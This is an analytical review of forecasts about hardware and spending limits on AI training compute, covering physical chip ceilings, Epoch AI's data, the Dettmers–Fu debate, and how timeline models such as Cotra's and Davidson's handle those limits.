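Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, gives the most distant ceiling. It estimates that chip technology can improve by about 2 orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about 6 in total if chips approach Landauer's bound. The first figure is Epoch's CMOS estimate, so it isn't independent support for that estimate. For the second, the paper assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits. Taking in two 8-bit numbers and returning one erases 8 bits, and the rest is an allowance for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, that allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

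This calculation charges each erasure at Landauer's minimum, where a bit is as likely to be wrong as right. At the reliability floor of 100 k_B T, the same ten erasures allow only 2.4 × 10^17 operations per joule, which removes about two of the six orders of magnitude. The table compares the ceilings with Rubin's efficiency in the same number format:

| What stays fixed | Ceiling (operations per joule) | Room above Rubin |
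|---|---|---|
| Digital CMOS, 16-bit numbers | 2.9 × 10^14 | 130–170× |
| Digital CMOS, 4-bit numbers | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240–310× |
| Ten reliable erasures per 8-bit operation | 2.4 × 10^17 | about 30,000× |
| Ten erasures at Landauer's bound | 3 × 10^19 | 3–4 million× |
| Only the laws of physics, with reversible computing | no known limit from erasure | – |

Rubin is further below its calculated ceiling at 4 bits than at 16 bits because its 4-bit arithmetic is only about 9 times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, rather than the 16 times assumed in Ho and colleagues' model. But smaller number formats can't supply gains for much longer, because 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching one, and each operation does less useful work with fewer bits.

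Hardware other than digital CMOS could in theory be more efficient. Neural networks tolerate small errors, so they could run on switches that operate below the reliability floor. Analog circuits can replace the thousands of switching events in a multiplication with a few transfers of charge. Mamaluy and colleagues argue that such designs could reach 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, in line with a US Department of Energy goal of improving efficiency 100-fold in ten years and 1,000-fold in twenty. But existing chips of this kind are no more efficient than Rubin's 4-bit rating. Katti and colleagues list an analog IBM research chip at 2.5 to 9.8 trillion operations per joule and Intel's brain-inspired Loihi 2 at 15 trillion.

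Reversible computing would avoid Landauer's bound. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backward, so it erases nothing, and it recovers the energy stored in its transistors instead of turning it into heat. To recover that energy, it has to charge and discharge the transistors slowly. Ideally, running ten times slower cuts the heat per operation to a tenth, but the owner needs ten times as many chips for the same output. At 2023 prices, replacing one H100 with ten slower chips would add $270,000 in hardware costs and save $2,700 in electricity over five years. That makes sense only if chips become far cheaper or a developer can't get more power at any price.

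## Forecasts that AI training compute would soon slow

Since 2018, people have also forecast how long AI developers can keep increasing training compute. That depends as much on how many chips developers can buy as on how good each chip is.

### A trend that could not last

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used to train the largest AI systems had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11-fold a year. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gave reasons to expect the trend to continue. Until about 2016, adding processors to a training run had brought diminishing returns, but larger batches, specialized chips and faster interconnects had since made it practical to use more processors, at least for some applications. Within two months, Carey (2018) questioned in *Interpreting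 AI compute trends* how long experiments could keep growing that fast.

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated when OpenAI's compute trend would become unaffordable. At Google's cloud prices, one petaFLOPS-day of compute (about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP) cost about $450. On the trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would take just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. A single model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and as much as annual US GDP by June 2026.

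Even if better chips doubled compute per dollar every two years, the last of those dates would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also calculated that by December 2025 one model would need every GPU in every data center for three years, and that having ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year. They put Nvidia's shipments to data centers at about 28 million GPUs a year, whereas Epoch AI cites 2.64 million for 2022. Their overestimate made the limit on chip supply look further away than it was, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion that the trend would break "within two to three years at the latest" and might already have broken.

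The forecasts were right that training compute would fall behind its earlier trend. That trend implied a model trained with about 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2021. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, three years later than the trend implied.

Growth had already slowed before the report. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had almost three years earlier. It used 600,000 times as much as AlexNet, which works out to 5.3-fold growth a year from 2012 to 2020. Epoch AI estimates 5-fold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Measured this way, the growth rate has barely changed since AlexNet, and the 11-fold rate describes an unusually fast period in the mid-2010s.

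### The inference that developers would turn elsewhere

Because of this limit, Lohn and Musser expected training compute to keep growing, but more slowly. They concluded that progress would have to rely less on more compute and more on better algorithms and specialized applications. They advised governments to invest in talented researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power.

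That inference has fared much worse. Developers could not sustain 11-fold growth a year, but they can grow compute much more slowly and still rely mainly on it. At 5-fold a year, compute grows almost 16,000-fold in six years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute of the five largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

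One of the report's three reasons for expecting a slowdown was the difficulty of coordinating many processors. The largest language model with a published cluster size had used 4,480 GPUs, and some experts doubted that developers could spread such models over many more. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs, each several times faster than the GPUs in the earlier cluster. Communication delays may still limit much larger runs, but they did not prevent training at the scale the experts had in mind.

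Better algorithms did become more important, as Lohn and Musser expected, but developers need compute to find them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies used much of their computing power for experiments with training methods before committing to long runs. Grok 4 illustrates why, since it was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Research on efficiency therefore gave developers another reason to buy chips. CSET itself later took a milder view in *Summary of Scaling AI*, which says that growth in compute has slowed this decade but that scaling "still provides a viable path to further progress."

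A forum writer who signs as Brian made a similar argument soon after GPT-4 came out, concluding that AI progress was slowing or about to slow. Brian quoted an estimate that training a model with 10 trillion weights would cost about $30 billion and take a million Nvidia A100 chips more than two years. By late 2026 the largest AI data center had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so that data center could train the model in about half a year.

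### Dettmers and the physical boundaries

In a 2020 forum comment, Tim Dettmers, then a PhD student at the University of Washington, argued that human-level AI would be physically impossible on classical computers. He listed limits including the size of atoms, the heat a chip can shed per unit of area and the speed of light, and wrote that AI would reach all of them "within a couple of years." He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic, and that networks designed to spread better over many chips might add another one or two.

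Dettmers didn't say what he was measuring in orders of magnitude. If he meant training compute, the 10,000-fold growth since 2020 has already reached even the most generous total, and compute is still growing. If he meant the speed of one chip, he may have been close. Nvidia's Rubin is 13 times as fast as the A100 of 2020 at 16-bit arithmetic, or 112 times as fast if its 4-bit rating counts. On either reading, he was wrong that models would "not improve much further." Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

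Dettmers, by then a professor, returned to the subject in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He wrote that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left and that GPU performance per cost had peaked around 2018.

His first argument is about moving data. A processor has to bring together information from different places, and he says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. Larger memories are therefore slower, because parts of them are further away. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient much faster than memory does, so a designer could build a chip that does arithmetic far faster than memory can supply the data. Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* puts the energy for a 16-bit multiplication at 1.1 picojoules and for one access to memory outside the chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules.

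Dettmers then argues that the gains since 2018 came from features that designers can add only once. He lists 16-bit numbers, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, special hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. His own research identified which low-bit number formats work best, and chipmakers have adopted its findings. He expects further changes to improve either memory or speed by worsening the other. Better designs for whole racks can still help, but he thinks those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

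Steady improvement in AI models requires exponentially more compute. Dettmers argues that while chips were getting exponentially cheaper, developers could pay for that compute with roughly linear growth in spending. Once chips stop getting cheaper, spending has to grow exponentially, which soon becomes impossible.

The argument about memory is weaker for training than for generating text, because in training a chip uses each number it fetches many times. The argument about number formats is harder to rebut, although forecasters have made it too early before. In 2022, Lohn and Musser wrote that reductions in precision were "quickly reaching practical limitations," but chipmakers went on to introduce 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic for AI. The claim is much more likely to be right now, because 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

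### Fu's reply

Within a week, Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, argued in a reply that developers use existing chips badly (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). Leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of a chip's peak speed, and text generation often less than 10%. Developers could also train with 4-bit numbers, which few yet did. Fu added that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect what clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips could do.

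These points cast doubt on a halt within a year or two, but they do not remove the ceiling. Raising utilization from 20% to an unattainable 100% would multiply effective compute by five, which is one year of growth at the current rate. Reaching a more realistic 40% would double it, which is about five months of growth. Better use of chips is also a one-time gain, like the features on Dettmers' list. In their January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dettmers stressed the limits on moving data and Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused. They could both be right, because a chip can be close to its final design and still be idle most of the time.

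The first of Dettmers' two years is over, and scaling has continued. The second runs to the end of 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs that this growth is slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips reaches customers.

### What a dollar of chips buys

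The claim that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 can be tested now. Epoch AI calculated the performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for inflation. It scored each chip by

operations per second × bits per number

so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the width of its numbers gets no credit. This removes most of the gain that Dettmers considers exhausted.

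By that measure, a dollar bought 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Progress was very uneven. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The table gives values for individual chips, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price:

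| Chip | Quarter of sale | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | early 2023 | 0.63 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | early 2023 | 0.80 |
| Nvidia GB200 | late 2024 | 1.72 |
| Nvidia GB300 | late 2025 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | late 2025 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | late 2025 | 5.88 |

Someone looking only at 2023 and early 2024 could reasonably have concluded that chips had stopped getting cheaper. Lohn and Musser had seen a similar pause earlier. The A100, released in 2020, offered only 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor.

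Data over a longer period partly support Dettmers. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. It is about 3.7 times as cost-effective as the A100, so cost-effectiveness rose about tenfold from the P100 to the A100. That works out to roughly 78% a year from 2016 to 2020 and 30% a year from 2020 to 2025. The comparison is rough because the A100's price dates from 2023, but it suggests that progress slowed after Nvidia added matrix units, the kind of one-time gain he describes. Cost-effectiveness kept improving, however, so his claim of a peak is wrong.

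The adjustment for number width is also incomplete. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is about nine times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, but the adjustment offsets only a factor of four, so its score is more than twice as high at 4 bits. Epoch AI also uses the price that outside customers pay for Nvidia's chips, which includes a large profit margin, but only the procurement cost for Google's and Amazon's. Nvidia could therefore improve the average a great deal by accepting a lower margin, without improving its technology.

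Specification sheets give a chip's peak speed, but its actual speed depends on memory, connections between chips, software and the model being run. The prices in the series cover only the chip or module, not the rest of the server. If memory had fallen further behind arithmetic, as Dettmers' argument implies, useful performance would have grown more slowly than peak speed. For AI agents, it grew faster in the most recent year. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold, while the 8-bit computing power of the world's chips had grown only 2.6-fold. The memory problem was therefore getting easier to manage when Dettmers expected it to dominate, though this doesn't refute him, because he expected rack-level improvements to help for another year or two.

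### An optimist grades himself

In late 2021 the forum writer Veedrac argued the opposite in the essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*. Veedrac claimed that transistors were still shrinking at a healthy pace and that there was often far more room left than supposed physical limits suggested. Veedrac added that even if shrinking stopped, developers would have the money and motive to keep scaling, and physics placed no effective bound on the size of an AI system.

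In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac graded these claims. Veedrac's whole verdict on the prediction that funding could grow and buy far more compute was "Yeah." AI chips got faster so quickly, partly because designers devoted many transistors to matrix arithmetic, that Veedrac could no longer isolate the contribution of smaller transistors.

The forecasts about transistors and memory did worse. Veedrac admits underestimating how serious the SRAM stall would be, and regrets giving so much space to Tesla's D1, a custom AI chip that failed. The essay also treated a long list of experimental memory technologies as reassurance that one would succeed. Veedrac now thinks that having ten prospective solutions helps much less than it seems to, because new nanotechnologies so rarely reach the market, and that the most boring solution is usually the most likely. For memory, that meant larger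 stacks of ordinary DRAM.

Dettmers was therefore closer on chip progress, while Veedrac was closer on total training compute. An AI forecaster in 2021 would have done better to follow Veedrac, because developers made up for slower progress in transistors by buying more transistors.

### Epoch's constraints for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study of whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030. Instead of extrapolating the trend alone, it estimated how much of each input a developer could obtain and how large a run that would support:

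| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

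The study concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible, and that power would limit further growth first, followed by chips.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1, whose 16,000 GPUs required 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

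So far the power estimates look cautious. The Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle already has about 1.1 gigawatts, so it reached the low end of the range for one campus about four years early. The largest campus would need to grow only about 1.5-fold a year to reach 6 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, much faster than chips have become more efficient. The study projected that all AI data centers in the United States would use about 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from 3 at the end of 2023. AI computing was already drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The two figures cover different areas, but the American total is probably well ahead of the projection.

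The chip estimate needs more arithmetic. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the world's total stock of AI computing power. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales have, then by the start of 2030 it reaches

15 million × 2.5⁴ ≈ 590 million H100-equivalents.

A developer that owned a fifth of these chips and used 80% of its share for training would be training on 94 million, close to the study's median of 100 million. If the stock only doubled each year, the same developer would be training on 38 million, still within the study's range. However, a fifth may be too high. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, while the study assumed that a single developer might hold 10 to 40%.

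The study also correctly predicted that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit chip production more than the supply of processor wafers would. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that they did in 2025.

Training compute still appears to be growing 4-fold a year, although developers no longer publish it. At that rate, it would rise from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to 1.3 × 10^27 in 2026. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same figure for the largest models of 2026 and a forecast of 2 × 10^28 by 2028.

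### The next predicted slowdown

Epoch AI has also forecast that growth in training compute will slow, because of a limit on how long training runs can usefully last rather than a physical limit on chips. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months waste money, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. It expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. If developers don't compensate with more chips, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

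Construction times may slow growth too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand about tenfold at a time and check the returns before paying for the next expansion. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. If each tenfold expansion took that long, compute would grow about threefold a year.

Lohn and Musser's argument about chip supply also applies to the present trend. At 40% of peak speed, 15 million H100s can perform about 1.9 × 10^29 operations in a year, so a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP uses about 0.7% of the world's annual capacity. Because training compute grows 5-fold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year. It would pass 16%, the share available to the developer in the example above, in 2030 or 2031. If the estimate for the largest run is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves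 by one year. After that, the largest runs could grow no faster than the chip supply, which would still be 2.5-fold a year at the current pace.

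## How AI timeline models handle hardware ceilings

The well-known AI timeline models all limit how fast computing can grow, but most limit spending rather than chips. The effect of a chip slowdown on a model's predicted date therefore depends on the model's spending assumptions.

### Cotra's six orders of magnitude

In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, operations per dollar grow steadily and then level off after about six orders of magnitude. At 49% a year, the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2023, a millionfold improvement takes 35 years, so a ceiling counted from 2020 would arrive around 2055. Cotra's forecasts centered on the 2050s, so the ceiling mostly affects the later half of her distribution.

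Cotra's allowance of six orders of magnitude is generous, since at today's electricity prices digital CMOS could offer at most about 2,000 times as many operations per dollar as an H100. She was counting on new technologies such as optical computing to supply the rest. She warned that her price forecasts were murky beyond about 2040, and that she had not read the chip industry's own forecasts or interviewed hardware experts.

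Her model also limits spending. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the budget then doubles every two years until 2040, when it reaches about $180 billion. Eventually it levels off at 1% of the largest economy's output.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that the assumption hardly mattered because developers seemed on track to build human-level AI before Moore's law breaks down. That reply also depends on a forecast, since nobody has built such a system yet.

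Forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk were more pessimistic than Cotra about hardware and spending. Their figures move her model's median date from about 2050 to about 2090, and slower spending growth is the largest single cause. But by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's cost, a developer had already exceeded the forecasters' spending figure for 2024 by 2022.

### Davidson's model and AI 2027

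Open Philanthropy published a successor by Tom Davidson in 2023. In Davidson's model, research improves hardware and software, so more money and researchers speed up that improvement. AI systems that can do research speed it up further.

The model's main early ceiling limits training to 10% of the world's computing hardware. With Davidson's original settings, training reaches that limit around 2029. After that, training compute grows only about 25% a year, plus slow gains in hardware efficiency. If the 10% limit applied to AI chips alone, training would reach it at about the same time, because the largest run uses an estimated 0.7% of those chips' annual capacity in 2026 and that share is doubling every year.

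The model allows very fast hardware progress after AI automates most work. In 2025 the researcher John Crox updated its inputs, and in his central scenario hardware efficiency rises about 10,000-fold in the two years around full automation. That is more than digital CMOS could deliver per dollar at today's electricity prices. The jump comes too late to affect the date when AI reaches human level, but it makes the model's projections for the following years much less reliable.

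AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, came with a supply-side compute forecast that estimated how good chips would be, how many manufacturers would make, and what share one developer could get. The scenario's model of AI research was cruder, because it treated human and AI labor as the only input to better software and left out the computing power researchers need for experiments.

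The same group corrected this in December 2025. Its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers moved from early 2027 to late 2031 in comparable runs. Slower projected growth in the leading developer's computing power and staff added about a year, and counting computing power for experiments added about another year. Most of the remaining three years came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding.

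### Which input caused the error

Crox's 2025 report card compared Davidson's inputs with what Epoch AI had since measured. The table uses the settings Crox lists, and the forecast for operations per dollar is what remains after dividing the total by the other two:

| Growth per year | Davidson's model | Observed by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| Operations per dollar | under 1.1× | 1.35–1.6× |
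| Algorithms | about 1.2× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | about 12× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 60% of the gap. Spending and hardware make up the rest in roughly equal parts, and Davidson was too pessimistic about both.

In a February 2026 review of Cotra's report, Alexander rates the hardware inputs more favorably. He thinks Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and hardware prices, but says they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year when it grew 10.7-fold. By his figures, algorithms improved 200% a year instead of the predicted 30%, which explains about three-quarters of the gap. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither model included. The two reviews disagree about how good the hardware forecasts were, but both find that the largest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress.

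Cotra based her algorithm forecast mainly on one study of image classifiers. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with 44 times fewer operations, so the number needed had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a system nobody has built. Even the study's unadjusted rate of 68% a year would have closed only about a quarter of the gap that Alexander reports. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and algorithms improve faster on tasks at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, ranging from about 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year.

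Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but in Crox's account, the new growth rates alone move full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from lowering the estimate of the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Crox chose the lower figure because he judged that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

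The compute requirement has just as much influence in Cotra's model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, said that changing only that input to what he considered reasonable gave a median of about 2030. This estimate may turn out to be the largest error, but nobody can check it until someone builds the system being forecast.

### A dispute about what drove progress

Alexander argues that Cotra's approach held up because AI improved through increases in effective compute, without the paradigm change that her critic Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected. A reply on the forum LessWrong counters that reasoning models, which produce better answers by doing more computation after training, are the kind of change Yudkowsky expected. Each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4.

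The reply also rejects Cotra's method of averaging several guesses at the compute requirement. One of her guesses counted all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, most of it in nematode worms. The reply argues that if a method produces an estimate like that, its other estimates are suspect too. Alexander defends the method, arguing that the extreme guesses cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the result.

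The reply is persuasive about reasoning models, since Epoch AI's capability index has risen more than twice as fast for them as for other models. But one commenter objected that longer reasoning brought roughly two years of progress almost for free and cannot do so repeatedly, because running it soon costs more than hiring people. The shift to reasoning makes memory more important for hardware forecasts, because generating text depends more on memory bandwidth than training does.

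### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028*, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov (2025) calculated what happens when AI developers can no longer increase their spending. The computers used to train leading models became about 160 times faster between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Their cost rose about 2.35-fold a year, to between $22 billion and $28 billion for a 2026 system. If that trend continued, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 cost barely plausible and the 2030 cost out of reach unless AI becomes far more capable by then.

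Once spending levels off, only price-performance still grows, at about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that gain would take

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

or until about 2050. This is a limit of cost, and it applies even if chips keep improving at their usual pace.

So far, construction has kept up with Nesov's trend. The 2026 system in the calculation has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and the largest data center already has the equivalent of 1.5 million. The 2028 system would need about 15 million. The next giant site that Epoch AI lists, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million by January 2028, so a developer would have to combine several sites of that size to stay on the trend.

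Commenters on the essay expected a milder slowdown. One split the growth in training compute into better chips (1.35-fold a year), more chips (1.65-fold) and a larger share for the biggest run (1.5-fold), which multiply to about 3.3-fold. The commenter expected the share to stop growing when investment stalls, but factories to keep expanding even when no single developer can raise its budget quickly. With chip production rising 1.3-fold a year and chips improving 1.2-fold, training compute would still grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov reached the same rate by allowing the biggest budgets to grow about 10% a year, and moved the date from 2050 to 2045.

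Lower profit margins would make less difference. Nvidia's margins are so high that selling chips at cost could cut the price of a training system by about 60%. At 1.4-fold growth a year, that one-time saving equals 2.8 years of growth. If the price cut came before 2030, it would speed up growth during the fast years and leave the later slowdown unchanged.

Another commenter expected AI progress to slow some time after compute growth did, because developers take time to learn how to use larger systems. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress might not slow noticeably until 2031 or 2032. A forecaster who sees models still improving in 2030 could therefore wrongly conclude that the limit on spending hadn't mattered.

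### A compute slowdown also slows algorithms

Cotra gave algorithms their own growth rate, so in her model they keep improving even if compute stalls. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) drop that assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast the time horizon, a metric from the AI testing group METR. It measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

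Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power. Ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so a steady rate of algorithmic progress requires steadily growing compute for experiments. If a developer's total research compute grows more slowly, training compute and algorithms both slow in proportion, which gives

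future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which roughly follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the old rate, so the whole slowdown comes from spending. Under these assumptions, AI agents would handle month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period.

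The evidence for the model is limited. The researchers compared versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, that differ in training compute but share algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for inefficient training, though the largest models fell somewhat below the line. The researchers don't consider this decisive. Alexander also notes that time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Strict proportionality can't explain that unless research compute also began growing faster then.

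The model also assumes that a lack of researchers, human or AI, never holds back progress. If AI systems can improve algorithms without more chips, a hardware slowdown will delay AI much less than the model implies.

### How much each halt would delay

The current growth rates show how differently a limit on chips and a limit on spending would affect training compute. Epoch AI's estimate of 5-fold growth a year is roughly the product of 3.5-fold growth in training costs and 1.49-fold growth in price-performance. The match isn't exact, because the product is 5.2 and the price-performance figure covers only the period since 2023. The table gives the time needed for another 1,000-fold increase:

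| What happens | Growth per year | Years to 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| Current trend continues | 5× | 4.3 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 5.4 |
| Price-performance stops improving | 3.5× | 5.5 |
| Both of these stop | 2.5× | 7.5 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.49× | 17 |

A complete halt in chip progress would add a little over a year, while a halt in spending growth would add about 13 years. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov assumes, the halt in spending growth would add more than 20 years.

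If training runs stopped getting longer, this would cause about as much delay as if chips stopped getting better. Part of the 3.5-fold growth in costs comes from using the same chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the longest runs will last a full year around 2029 (90% confidence interval: 2026 to 2036) and that much longer runs are unlikely under current conditions. This limit gets far less attention than the end of Moore's law, although it is probably closer.

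Whitfill and colleagues' model translates these rates into AI capabilities, assuming that growth in training compute is a reasonable proxy for growth in all research compute. The doubling time of the time horizon would lengthen from seven months to nine without better chips, and to about 28 months without growth in spending.

The table understates how hard it would be to absorb a halt in chip progress, because its figures assume that developers can always find the money. On the current trend, a 1,000-fold increase in compute requires spending about 200 times as much on the largest training run, which would raise a $1 billion budget to about $200 billion. If chips stop improving, the same increase requires 1,000 times as much spending, or $1 trillion.

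### The money in 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains how leading developers have expanded their computing power so quickly. OpenAI's has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could outpace the rest of the industry because they started with a small share of the world's working AI chips, about 15 to 20% between them at the end of 2025.

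Leading developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute for long. If two developers with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the industry. To let them keep quadrupling, total investment in AI chips and data centers would have to more than double every year, even with better chips.

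That investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. But it sees no reason to expect AI progress to stall in 2029, since even flat investment would keep adding chips to the world's stock for years.

A halt in chip progress would delay developers much more once they can no longer raise training budgets as fast as they do now. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. If training budgets grow at that rate, another 1,000-fold increase in compute takes 7.4 years with chips improving at the current pace, or 13 years if chips stop improving. The delay is then more than five years, compared with just over one year if training costs keep growing at today's rate.

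So far, lenders and investors have continued to provide funding. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding. Yet an August case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to getting more computing power. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

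In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 to need 6 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data center at about $38 billion, so 6 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion. A single company would struggle to raise that much, but it's less than a quarter of what the whole industry is investing this year.

### When chips and spending slow together

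The table treats chips and spending as independent, but each affects the other. Developers pay for larger training runs with revenue and money from investors who expect the next model to earn more. Better chips help justify that investment by making each model cheaper to run. If chips stopped improving, a developer that wanted to serve ten times as much computation would need ten times as many chips at the same price, and customers would have to cover the whole increase. Spending would probably grow more slowly. If its growth fell from 3.5-fold to 2-fold a year while price-performance stayed the same, a 1,000-fold increase in compute would take ten years instead of 5.5.

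Longer chip lifetimes would partly offset the slowdown from a hardware ceiling. AI chips lose value quickly because better ones replace them, so their owners have to earn back the cost within a few years. If new chips were no better, old ones would stay competitive until they wore out. Owners could spread the cost over more years, and more of each year's investment would go toward expansion instead of replacement. This would not fully make up for losing hardware gains that compound every year.

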